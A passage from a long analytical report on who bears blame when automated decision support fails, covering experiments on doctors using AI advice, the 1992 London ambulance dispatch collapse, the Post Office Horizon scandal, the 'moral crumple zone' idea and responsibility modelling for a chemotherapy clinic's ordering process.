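Liu and Wu also report that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely in the dynamic group than in the control group. They define this calibration as the absolute difference between confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The difference was 0.040 in the dynamic group and 0.150 in the control group.

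If this is an average over individual cases, 0.040 is hardly believable, because the doctors would almost have had to know which of their answers were wrong when they submitted them. The dynamic group got about 28% of its final diagnoses wrong. Even if the doctors had been completely confident in every correct diagnosis, which adds nothing to the score, their confidence in the wrong ones would have had to average about 0.14 to reach 0.040. That is less than 2 on the original scale of 1 to 7.

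The number makes more sense if Liu and Wu first averaged each doctor's confidence and accuracy over the ten cases and then compared the averages. They may also have kept the sign of the difference, so that the scores of overconfident and underconfident doctors cancelled out. The standard deviation in the dynamic group was 0.084, about twice the average, which would be unusual if the scores could not fall below zero.

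On that reading, the dynamic group's average confidence was about 0.76 for an accuracy of 0.72, and the equal group's was about 0.88 for an accuracy of only 0.50. The equal group would then have been the most confident and the least accurate, which would be a serious warning about telling doctors that they share responsibility with the AI's developers. However, a score of this kind cannot show whether a doctor knew which of her diagnoses were doubtful. A doctor who was 70% confident about every case and got seven out of ten right would score perfectly, though her confidence would be no help in deciding which patients needed a second opinion. The data for individual cases would settle the matter. (The abstract also gives the control group's standard deviation as 0.105, while the table gives 0.145. The table's figure is the one that produces the published interval.)

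### How observers judge a doctor who rejects the AI

A Jordanian cardiologist said in an interview that if a doctor overrode the AI and the patient did badly, people would ask why the doctor had ignored it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether people judge doctors this way. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, collected in 2023 and 2024. The choice of countries matters because American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, while German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

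Each participant read one version of a story about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed her and she sued. Laypeople imagined they were jurors, and doctors imagined they were expert witnesses. Both groups rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

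The results are easiest to follow if the ratings are grouped by the dose that Ella received:

| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | American laypeople | German doctors | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

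Among the American laypeople, the AI's support raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose she gave. The German doctors gave it the most weight when the dose was nonstandard, and it raised the rating by 0.76 points. The German laypeople seem to have given it little weight when the dose was nonstandard, but it did raise their rating of a doctor who gave the standard dose. All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who gave a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

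This partly confirms the cardiologist's fear. A doctor who rejects conventional advice from the AI, and whose patient then comes to harm, looks less reasonable than one who accepted it. But when the AI recommended something unusual, Tacconelli and colleagues found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting it. They call the two "statistically equivalent", which is too strong. Their test treats a difference as negligible if it is smaller than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points on this scale. Yet they treat the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice among American laypeople as an important finding. Among German doctors, the data are consistent with an advantage of up to 0.75 points for accepting the unusual advice.

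The average rating was above the middle of the scale in every version, so even the least popular decision did not strike people as clearly unreasonable. An average also cannot show how a jury would decide after days of testimony and argument. Still, if doctors come to believe that matching the AI's advice protects them in court, they have a reason to accept it whether or not it is right. Some of what looks like automation bias on a ward could then be self-protection by doctors who checked the advice, doubted it, and followed it anyway.

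These judgements concern a doctor who was free to choose, but people may also hold someone with little control responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals, but 21 of the 34 named them for an ordinary journey and 19 for an emergency, more than named the manufacturer or the fire department. Those who chose the crew for both kinds of journey gave them about 85% of the responsibility.

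The survey was small and had no comparison group. The respondents were also imagining their own job, and a crew that must be ready to intervene has some control. Even so, their answers contrast with the drone experiment, in which people with almost no choice felt less responsible. Professionals may accept responsibility because of the job they hold, whatever the equipment lets them do. One respondent would refuse to switch on automated driving if drivers might still be held responsible for crashes that the system caused.

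### What a ten-minute simulation cannot show

In the drone experiment, participants could refuse the software's options but had no way to create a workaround. They used the system alone for about ten minutes and could affect the drone only by pressing buttons. They could not telephone a colleague, try another control or agree with the next overseer on a better way to handle high winds.

The informal practices in the field studies took much longer to develop and depended on other people. The chemotherapy nurse needed a pharmacist who trusted her enough to accept an unsigned order. Operators at the steel mill had learned which grades of steel tended to bend. If a hospital introduced stricter software, its staff might comply for the first week, then learn over the next six months which fields it did not check. A brief experiment could measure that initial compliance but would miss the later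 workarounds, whether useful or dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that people's reactions to restriction change over time. *Give Me a Choice* reports that participants with only one action available felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than the others did, and that these differences grew over the ten situations. The paper also describes a study of loan officers whose main job had become entering information into an AI system and telling applicants what it had decided. The officers began to manipulate the information to influence the decisions. This restored some of their control, but it could also have led to loans for people who should not have received them, and the record would have shown only that the AI had approved them.

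Feeling less responsible may also have effects that only appear over months. The chemotherapy nurse checked for missing orders without being told to, because she felt responsible for more than her assigned tasks. If restrictive software gradually weakens that feeling, staff might stop making such checks long before anyone notices, even if the software still allows them. The drone experiment makes this a reasonable worry, but its participants had no optional checks to abandon, so it cannot show whether this happens.

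The benefits measured in a single session may not last either. Liu and Wu accept that doctors could tire of repeated reminders. That would be consistent with the Pennsylvania trial, where the alert worked best in the first three months. Doctors may also get better at using AI as they learn where it tends to go wrong, but ten unfamiliar cases give them little chance to learn this.

A longer experiment could answer some of these questions. Researchers could have teams use the same simulated ordering system every week for several months, with a telephone, paper forms and a pharmacist who could choose to accept an unsigned order. They could randomly assign teams to software that either blocks unsigned orders or allows and records them, then omit a few prescriptions and insert a few wrong recommendations. Observers would see whether teams whose software blocked unsigned orders found other routes,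 how many patients would have missed treatment or received the wrong drug, and whether anyone was still looking for missing orders at the end.

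## Inquiries and court records after failures

A simulation lasts minutes, but some failures unfold over days or decades, and an inquiry or court may then spend months establishing who did what. The records can show whom people first blamed and what the evidence later indicated. Two British public services have long records of this kind: the London Ambulance Service, which automated its dispatch in 1992, and the Post Office, whose Horizon accounting system wrongly showed money missing from its branches.

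### Choosing an ambulance

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the service handled 999 calls in the early 1990s. A control assistant wrote the details of each call on a form, which a conveyor belt carried across the control room. A colleague checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes on where each vehicle was and whether it was free. The control room telephoned the ambulance station or radioed the crew. Stations and crews could also decide among themselves which vehicle to send.

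Managers had good reasons to want a better system. Staff lost time searching map books and moving paper, and relied on memory to spot duplicate calls. The inquiry team found unanimous support for computerising the work. Ambulances were supposed to reach 95% of calls within 14 minutes. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that London managed 64%, compared with 97.4% in Greater Manchester (Hansard, 1992).

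Managers also thought that letting stations and crews choose the vehicle was outdated and bad for patients. They expected the new computer to end the practice by proposing the nearest available ambulance, whichever station it came from. They may have been right about some of the choices. A station might send another crew because the nearest one was still cleaning its vehicle or was due to go home.

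For months before the full launch, staff used the computer alongside paper. Each division's allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher, and they could correct a vehicle's recorded status and override the computer's suggestion. At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the service stopped using paper and began to treat London as a single area. It also rearranged the control room, which separated allocators from radio operators. Staff now had to use the ambulances the computer proposed, and some call takers could send an ambulance less than 11 minutes away without involving an allocator.

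The computer's proposals depended on near-perfect information about each ambulance's location and status. This information was often wrong because of radio black spots, crowded channels, faulty equipment, and crews who pressed the wrong button or none. Staff could cope with the errors early in the morning, but as calls increased, they corrected fewer, and the computer lost track of more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to one incident, or a distant ambulance when a nearer one was free. It also produced exception messages, which flagged discrepancies for staff to resolve, faster than anyone could clear them, and some scrolled off the screen. People still waiting rang again, and the average ringing time peaked at around ten minutes.

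The service had told staff to speak to crews as little as possible that day. This cleared the radio channels, so more of the computer's instructions reached the ambulances. But with so little talk, nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate instructions, and the inquiry team thought this cancelled out the benefit. Their finding is good evidence that staff and crews had been correcting the computer's mistakes in ordinary conversation.

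Stations and crews could still send a different vehicle from the one the computer had chosen. A telephone call could have settled this under the old arrangement, but now it left the computer with the wrong status for two vehicles and generated another exception message. The inquiry team described the system as a "strait jacket" within which staff still tried to keep some local flexibility, and thought these attempts added to the confusion. Dobson and colleagues had expected staff in the chemotherapy clinic to find new workarounds if software blocked the old one. London's crews could keep using almost the same workaround, although it was more dangerous under the new system.

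### Lost discretion, faulty software or too many calls

Bottomley told Parliament that calls had increased dramatically. The inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients on 26 and 27 October than on an average day that month, and that calls were only 6% above average after allowing for the extra repeat calls. The overload was therefore largely a result of the failure, although the service also had too few people answering the telephones, which better software would not have solved.

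The service went live with 81 known software problems unresolved. It had classed two as severe and another 44 as likely to worsen service to patients. An earlier mistake in a formula had hidden every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody corrected it until that October. The inquiry team still concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" and did what its designers had intended. They meant only that the computer kept running, and they blamed the design for needing information that London's radios and crews could not supply.

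The computer did fail in a technical sense on 4 November. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in a piece of code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the system froze. The standby computer did not take over, and nobody had tested whether it would. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had not lost any, then went back to paper and voice.

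Disruption was severe on 26 October, when the software kept running, but slight on 4 November, when it stopped altogether. After the first failure, the service had gone back to printed forms and let stations choose their own vehicles again, which worked reasonably well for a week. The staff's greater freedom to intervene may have helped limit the second disruption, but the service had also put more call takers on each shift, and the crash happened at a quiet hour. The inquiry team concluded that the computer lost track of the ambulances because the changes of 26 October had made it extremely difficult for staff to correct it. Their reasoning is convincing, but they could not measure how much of the delay came from the loss of discretion and how much from bad radio links or slow software.

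It is also unclear how much harm the delays did. According to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, union leaders attributed up to 20 deaths to the failure, but managers strongly disputed this. The inquiry team noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. The lack of such a finding is less reassuring than it seems, because a coroner may be unable to tell whether a heart attack patient would have lived if the ambulance had come half an hour sooner.

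### Blaming the crews

Two days after the launch, Bottomley said that crews must understand that "they must press the buttons at the right moment" for the computer to work. Her department had already taken this line. In the debate on the inquiry's findings (Hansard, 1993), an opposition MP said that only five days before the system collapsed, a junior minister had described the problem as behavioural rather than technical. The service's managers constantly attributed the system's problems to wilful misuse by crews.

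The inquiry team found some circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse but no direct evidence, and thought misuse could have been only one of many causes. A crew that failed to report its status might have been resisting the system, treating a patient, or giving up after the terminal repeatedly failed to send the message. The control room's screen would have shown the same wrong status in all three cases.

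The people who lost their posts were at the top of the organisation. The chief executive, John Wilby, resigned within two days of the failure. The inquiry team later found that he had set the project's budget and its first deadline without discussing them with the service's board. The board did not know that suppliers had challenged the deadline, and it had not asked. The regional health authority, which was legally accountable for the service, had repeatedly raised concerns about the computer and accepted bland assurances.

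When the inquiry reported in February 1993, the board's chairman, Jim Harris, stepped down too. He told reporters that Wilby had endorsed the system and that it was not for the board to overrule him, but also said it would be unfair to put all the blame on one man. Bottomley admitted that her statement about excessive calls had not been strictly accurate, and said she had relied on what others told her. She also agreed that the lines of accountability between the service and ministers had been inadequate.

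In Dobson and colleagues' terms, the board was an authority that lacked the information to judge the person who answered to it. The inquiry team said that the lines of accountability "looked secure on paper". An organisation chart would have shown who had consequential responsibility for the new system, but the board could not have learned from it that the software was unready.

### A shortfall on the screen

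A subpostmaster runs a local post office under contract, often inside a shop or other small business. From about 2000, the Post Office required subpostmasters to use Horizon, which recorded each branch's transactions and produced its accounts. About 550 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, later brought a group action against the Post Office. The judge's ruling, *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), describes what happened when Horizon showed a shortfall. The Post Office maintained that a mistake or dishonesty in the branch must have caused it, and subpostmasters had to pay unless they could prove that they were not responsible.

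Horizon produced a figure, which the Post Office treated as a debt under its reading of the contract. The system made no recommendations, so it was at most a limited kind of decision support.

In the early years, a subpostmaster could sometimes postpone the debt. Post Office's *Branch Suspense Accounts and trading statements* explains that branches used to do their accounts weekly. With their manager's approval, subpostmasters could carry a shortfall into the next period by putting it in a local suspense account. This was official procedure, but it served a similar purpose to a workaround. If an assistant had entered a deposit twice, for example, the mistake might be found the following week. Until then, the shortfall stayed visible in the accounts.

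The Post Office removed suspense accounts from branches in 2005 as part of IMPACT, a programme to redesign its accounting. A consultant who joined the programme in 2002 told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) that the company wanted to review its business processes and see how its systems could support them better. Branches had also produced a weekly cash account, which somebody signed and copied to the Post Office. The *IMPACT R3 Branch Trading Issues Report* describes a plan to replace this account with figures that Horizon generated automatically, which would feed the Post Office's ledgers every day.

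The Post Office had more than 11,000 branches and good reason to want losses settled promptly, and a suspense account can hide a theft for a while. It could also reasonably ask subpostmasters to explain missing cash, but they needed to be able to find out how the accounts arrived at their figures. Six lead claimants gave evidence that they had tried to investigate their shortfalls and could not, because of how Horizon operated and how the Post Office behaved. They asked the Post Office for help and did not get it. One of them, Alan Bates, had worked with computers and asked for more training, but the Post Office told him he was not entitled to it. It later ended his contract while he was challenging Horizon's accuracy.

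Some subpostmasters found their own ways to check Horizon's figures. Computer Weekly reports that in 2006 a subpostmaster called Kelly, who had a degree in computer science, began producing a second balance alongside Horizon's, using a program written by another subpostmaster. This is the kind of informal repair to expect if the argument about workarounds is right. The second balance could show that Horizon's figure was wrong, but it gave Kelly no power to change it. The Post Office prosecuted 51 subpostmasters in the year that Kelly reported a bug in Horizon.

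A subpostmaster who could neither explain a shortfall nor afford to pay it might declare cash that was not there so that the accounts balanced. This was the easiest workaround, but it was a crime. Courts convicted some of the claimants of false accounting, and others of theft or fraud. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters itself, so it was the prosecutor as well as the creditor and the owner of the disputed records. By contrast, the nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study could usually expect a reprimand at worst for scanning a barcode on a doorframe.

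The loss of the suspense accounts left subpostmasters with less time and fewer options, but the rule about who had to prove what did more damage. In 2004, while the accounts still existed, Lee Castleton's branch showed a loss of £26,000 that he could not explain. Computer Weekly's *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Offices head on a spike* reports that the Post Office demanded he cover it. His barrister said the company had made an example of him to deter others from challenging Horizon. Subpostmasters needed a manager's approval to use a suspense account, and the delay helped only if somebody eventually found the error.

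The Horizon case shows that automation can leave people answering for figures they can neither examine nor correct, but it does not show that branch accounts were more reliable when subpostmasters kept them on paper.

### Two decades to reverse the blame

In December 2019, Fraser gave a second High Court judgment, on the software itself, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6)* (2019). The claimants' barristers report in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020) that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled in the subpostmasters' favour. Errors in the system could cause unexplained losses in a branch's accounts.

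A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It deals with what happened to the victims and with their compensation. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the Post Office held some people liable for small amounts, while others went to prison. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. (Computer Weekly gives a figure of 736 for 2000 to 2015, but this counts prosecutions by the Post Office.)

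The first volume also deals briefly with what the Post Office knew. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes Williams's conclusion that senior employees, and some less senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Someone who knew and still pursued a subpostmaster for the money did something much worse than someone who failed to ask.

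The remaining five volumes of the Post Office Inquiry's final report should give more detail on who did what. Sir Wyn Williams wrote on 8 July 2026 that he was still some months from finishing (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in the second and third volumes, and expected to send the rest over the following months. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the police are waiting for the report before recommending any charges.

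The Post Office has accepted blame as an organisation. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, apologised without reservation and said that many people had made choices over two decades that caused serious harm, but he did not name any of them (Post Office, 2025). In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, he said that 9,100 people had by then received more than £1.2 billion in compensation.

The law requires Williams to tell people in advance if he intends to criticise them, and to consider their replies. This is fair, even though it lengthens the wait for victims, some of whom are elderly. Subpostmasters got much less protection. They had to disprove a computer's figure without the records they needed, while the Post Office could suspend them at once. Mrs Stubbs, one of the lead claimants, had 27 years' experience when the Post Office locked her out of her branch.

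### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure they could hardly control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that the accident came mainly from the way the pilots and the automation interacted. Aviation authorities certify the autopilot but not that interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any sense that its certificate recognised, so the crew was the only part of the system left to blame.

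Kroll and colleagues also apply the idea to the Uber test car that killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018. The automated driving system failed to recognise the victim, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. This is a harder case than Horizon because the driver could have watched the road and braked. Kroll and colleagues argue that people who monitor automation without controlling it tend to lose track of what is happening, which makes them a poor backup. An employer who knows this and relies on a safety driver anyway shares the blame, but the driver may still deserve some.

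The people who took the blame in these cases had very different amounts of control:

| Who took blame | What they could do | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots of Air France 447 | Fly the aircraft | An interaction with the automation that nobody had certified |
| Uber's safety driver | Watch the road and brake | Attention fades when a machine does the driving |
| London ambulance crews | Report their status and location | Unreliable terminals, crowded radio channels and a request to avoid talking |
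| The ambulance service's chief executive | Set the budget and the deadline | Pressure from above to improve response times |
| Subpostmasters | Count the cash and check their own entries | No means of finding out how Horizon had produced its figure |

Subpostmasters fit Elish's description best, because they had almost no control over Horizon's errors and suffered the most for them. They also differ from the operators she describes in two ways. First, after a crash the dispute is about who caused it, not whether it happened, but a shortfall reported by Horizon might not exist, so subpostmasters could be blamed for losing money that was never missing. Second, the Post Office did not have to look for somebody to blame afterwards, because it relied on contracts that subpostmasters had already signed.

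The ambulance crews only partly fit the description of a crumple zone. Ministers and managers blamed them in public, but an inquiry corrected this within four months, and the two men who resigned had run the service. The chief executive did not fit it, because he had made the decisions about the budget and the deadline that the inquiry team criticised. However, his resignation might have shielded the people above him from blame if the inquiry had not also examined the board and the regional authority. The authority's chairman said afterwards that the authority had already decided to move the chief executive out of his post.

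Kroll and colleagues use the term for a human who absorbs responsibility whether or not that person could have helped prevent the failure. This broader meaning is easier to apply but less useful for deciding whether the blame is fair, because it would cover both an operator who fell asleep and one whose controls did not work. Under the narrower meaning, which requires that the operator had little control, the investigator has to establish what the operator could have done. None of these cases is a responsibility gap, because in each one somebody had made a decision for which they could fairly be held responsible.

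### The nurse who checks the chatbot

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. They imagine a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not have. If the nurse who checks its advice misses the error, people will blame the nurse instead of the chatbot. They think organisations often put a person in this position instead of working out whether the technology suits the task. The person then has to "repair" the software's advice to make it fit the work, frequently without the necessary information.

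The chatbot example is hypothetical, but it resembles what the hospital workers interviewed by Abu Assab and colleagues feared. It also resembles London in 1992, when Bottomley expected crews to press the right buttons so that the computer had accurate information. In both cases, the system works only if somebody makes up for its weaknesses, and its owners can call any lapse human error.

The paper also distinguishes a reliable component from a safe system. AI developers often measure safety by how a model scores on standard tests, but those scores are weak evidence of what will happen once people use it at work. The Post Office made a similar mistake when it defended Horizon as "robust". If Horizon had got only one weekly account in 10,000 wrong, the 11,000 branches would still have had about 57 wrong accounts a year. An engineer could reasonably be proud of that record, but the Post Office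 would have been wrong to treat every shortfall as proof that the subpostmaster was at fault.

Kroll and colleagues don't conclude that people should always be free to overrule a machine. They quote a safety manual from 1915, when factory owners and machine designers tended to blame injuries on careless workers. The manual recommended machines that would not continue until the operator had taken the necessary safety step. Such a hard stop protects workers from blame as well as injury, but the designer has to know in advance what the safe step is. The designer of a press knows this. To build a hard stop into London's ambulance dispatch system, its designers would have had to know which ambulance was really free.

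A mid-air collision raised the question of whether pilots had to follow an automated warning or could depart from it. People who can override a system may not know whether the rules allow it, so they could be blamed whether they follow the system or override it.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries follow disasters, so their reports provide little evidence of how often the same arrangements work. The London inquiry team noted that other British ambulance services had introduced computers successfully, one stage at a time. Some of their crews probably also lost the freedom to choose vehicles, perhaps without harm. Kroll and colleagues' evidence has the same limitation, because they illustrate each lesson with accidents in which earlier researchers had already identified it. Rushed schedules and silenced critics may be just as common in organisations that never have an accident.

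Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The London inquiry team wrote that pressure may have blinded managers to difficulties that "perhaps in retrospect seem rather more obvious". Investigators know which of a project's many complaints turned out to matter. By launch day, staff had filed 1,513 reports of problems with the dispatch system, and its managers had to decide which of those still unresolved could wait. But some of the London warnings were specific enough to be clear at the time. In March 1992, for example, the service's own systems manager reported that the communications software was failing almost daily and that nobody had tested the network under a full load.

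An inquiry's independence can also depend on who commissioned it. The regional health authority that commissioned the London inquiry was responsible for the ambulance service and had reason to fear criticism. The three investigators had about three months and treated all evidence as confidential, so readers cannot check what the crews told them. However, they criticised the authority, which is some evidence of their independence.

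The Horizon inquiry has been far more thorough. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* counts 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses who gave evidence in person and more than 270,000 documents. Even so, Computer Weekly's *Post Office cant access records of all money paid to it* reports that subpostmasters' payments for shortfalls went into a general suspense account and that the records are incomplete, so some people may never be able to prove how much they paid.

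Court records have a different bias because each side tells the court what helps its case. The lead claimants wanted compensation, and the Post Office had told the court that a defeat would threaten its existence. Fraser's first judgment was about the contracts, and he stressed that he was not deciding whether Horizon worked. His second judgment is stronger evidence on that question because it followed a trial about the software.

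These records preserve informal practice least well. Ramduny-Ellis and Dix (2006), in *Modelling in Practice*, set out to use the London report to map who had held causal and consequential responsibility for the ambulance dispatch system. The report supported a broad account of which organisations had failed, but apart from its description of the manual system, it gave too little detail about how the work had been done and how it had changed. To locate the responsibilities, Ramduny-Ellis and Dix would have needed to know, for example, who at a station chose the vehicle, whom that person told, and whether anybody in the control room could object. They mapped the production of their own book instead, because they could read the emails and knew which authors had missed their deadlines.

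## Designing and overseeing decision support

Ramduny-Ellis and Dix had only an inquiry report from which to learn how London's ambulance staff had worked, but a hospital planning new software can still ask its staff. Sommerville suggests organising what they say with responsibility assignment modelling, which produces a set of diagrams showing who carries out each task and who answers for each result.

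### Drawing who acts and who answers

The procedure has seven steps, though Sommerville does not insist on the order:

1. List the agents, which may be people, roles, organisations or automated systems.
2. Find out what each agent is responsible for, mainly by talking to the people involved, and keep causal and consequential responsibilities apart.
3. Restate each consequential responsibility as goals, and note what evidence would show that its holder had met them.
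4. List the processes that make up the causal responsibilities, including what should happen when something goes wrong.
5. Draw a diagram that links each goal to whoever answers for it.
6. Draw a second diagram that links each process to whoever carries it out, both normally and in exceptional circumstances.
7. Check the two diagrams against each other.

The last step may reveal that no process serves a particular goal, or that nobody is assigned to collect some of the evidence. Analysts should also compare the diagrams with the management structure. In the hospital with the bed database, the ward nurses reported to a separate manager, not to the administrator in charge of bed allocation. A designer who did not know this might have built a screen for the administrator to send the nurses instructions, which they could have ignored.

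Much of the benefit comes from the discussion that the diagrams provoke. In Sommerville's simplest example, only the treasurer of an investment club manages the cash account. Once the members notice this, they can appoint a deputy or deliberately accept a risk that they had created by accident when they divided the work.

Sommerville calls such a weakness a responsibility vulnerability, meaning a state in which somebody may fail to carry out a responsibility and the wider system may fail as a result. He names six. All of them could have arisen in the chemotherapy clinic, where a nurse sent the pharmacy an unsigned order if the consultant had forgotten to prescribe:

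| Vulnerability | Meaning | How it could arise in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has a critical task, often because designers considered only normal conditions | Nobody officially has to check the day before that an order exists |
| Duplicated | Two agents each believe the task is theirs | The nurse sends an unsigned order, and the consultant remembers late and sends another |
| Uncommunicated | The task belongs to a role, but nobody has told the person in that role | A temporary consultant does not know that ordering the drugs is part of the job |
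| Misassigned | The holder lacks the competence or resources for the task | A nurse copies last month's dose for a patient whose kidneys have since got worse |
| Overloaded | The holder cannot meet all their responsibilities together | A consultant with a full day of appointments forgets an order |
| Fragile | Nobody can take over a critical task if the holder is unavailable | The consultant is off sick and no other doctor may order |

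Duplicate orders are merely wasteful if they are identical, but if they differ, the pharmacist has to find out which is right before preparing either.

### The check missing from the clinic

A model of the clinic needs at least two goals. The drugs must be ready when the patient arrives, and patients may receive only drugs that a competent prescriber has approved for that session. The consultant is accountable for both. The evidence for the first goal is a record of which sessions went ahead on time, and the evidence for the second is a timestamped signature that can be compared with the time of treatment.

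There are five processes: deciding on the treatment, writing the order, screening it, making up the drugs and giving them. Normally the consultant writes the order. The official rules don't specify who writes it if the consultant does not, so an analyst would draw the nurse's routine as the exception, with the nurse as the agent who takes over.

Comparing the goals with the processes shows a gap in the routine. The second goal depends on the signature arriving before the treatment, but nobody in Dobson and colleagues' account has the task of making sure that it does. The pharmacist has already accepted the order, and the consultant signs when free. The nurse and the pharmacist might each assume that the other is waiting for the signature, and a program that copied the routine would have the same gap.

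The nurse presumably reports to a nursing manager and the pharmacist to a chief pharmacist, so the consultant may be unable to authorise what either of them is doing. If the hospital wants the routine to continue, someone senior to all three has to approve it.

### Four ways to change the ordering

The hospital could redesign the ordering in at least four ways. The entries below are predictions based on what the clinic's staff did and how similar software has worked elsewhere.

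| Redesign | Who can order | Who answers | Evidence kept | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The consultant | The consultant | Times of the reminder and the order | Nurses stop checking because they assume that the reminder has worked |
| Delegated ordering with later signature | The nurse provisionally, then the consultant | The consultant for the treatment, the nurse for preparing the order correctly | Both names and times | The consultant signs without reading, or does not sign in time |
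| Emergency access with review | Any clinician with access to the emergency route | That clinician for using it, the reviewer for checking its use | Name, reason and the reviewer's finding | Routine use gives the reviewer too many cases to examine |
| Hard stop | The consultant | Formally the consultant, though the nurse has to face the patient | Refused orders | The patient misses the session, or staff borrow a login |

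A reminder is the smallest change because it does not reassign any official responsibility. It is little help when the consultant is away, and it depends on the appointment list. If a secretary books a patient by telephone that afternoon and does not update the list, the consultant gets no reminder.

Delegation deals with absence better, but it gives more work to the consultant, whose overload caused the trouble. Sommerville notes that a person who delegates a task normally becomes the authority for it, so the consultant would have to judge how well the nurses prepared their orders. A consultant with 30 provisional orders to sign might also approve a wrong dose, much as doctors in experiments have accepted wrong advice from an AI system. The hospital could reduce that risk by limiting provisional orders to treatment plans that a consultant has already approved, and by showing any new blood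 results beside the signature box.

Emergency access is poorly suited to situations that arise every week, because exceptions could become as routine as they were in the hospital that Rostad and Edsberg studied. Somebody would also need paid time to review each use, or the review would become another responsibility assigned to nobody. Emergency access would suit another doctor better than a nurse without training in prescribing, who should not be able to bypass the prescriber altogether.

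The hard stop protects the second goal but works against the first, just as the alert in the Pennsylvania trial delayed some patients' treatment. However, its effect depends largely on which step the software blocks. An unapproved drug can harm a patient only once it is given, so the hospital could let the nurse place an order freely and have the software refuse to release the drugs until somebody competent has signed. The software can establish with certainty whether a signature exists.

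The clinic would probably do best to combine a reminder, a provisional order and a required signature. The consultant gets the reminder the day before. If no order exists by the evening, the nurse places a provisional one, and the pharmacy makes up the drugs but cannot release them until the consultant or a named deputy signs. This would waste some drugs when a doctor changed the dose at the last minute, and a deputy who had never met the patient might sign too readily or refuse to sign at all. To find out whether the change was worthwhile, the hospital would have to count cancelled sessions, discarded drugs and doses given without approval, before and after it.

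### Putting the developers on the diagram

If the software also recommended a dose, the clinic's model would need more agents. Ryan, Porter and colleagues show how to add them in *What's my role?*, which applies responsibility modelling to AI systems that could injure people. Besides the staff who use the system, their diagrams include the people who collected the training data, the suppliers of software tools, the developers and the regulators. Each link is labelled with one of the four senses of responsibility that Porter and colleagues distinguish.

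The analysts then take each task and ask what would happen if somebody did it late, incorrectly or insufficiently, if nobody did it, if two people did it, or if it was assigned to someone unsuitable or overloaded. In the 1970s, engineers in the chemical industry developed this method of questioning a process with standard prompts.

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and each time it discarded the path it had recorded for her, so the warning to the safety driver came late. Their diagram connects the driver's late reaction to this warning, and the warning to the company's weak risk assessment. It also includes the company's failure to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said that the company was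 not criminally liable, and it settled the civil claim out of court. The diagram shows how much had gone wrong before the driver had to brake. But Ryan and colleagues worked from the accident report, so it cannot show that they would have found these weaknesses beforehand.

Their second case looks ahead to the use of a program they were developing. The program estimates whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, or an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and may disregard it. The analysis showed that someone needed to check the quality of the software tools used to build the program, and that gaps in the training records could make predictions worse for some kinds of patient.

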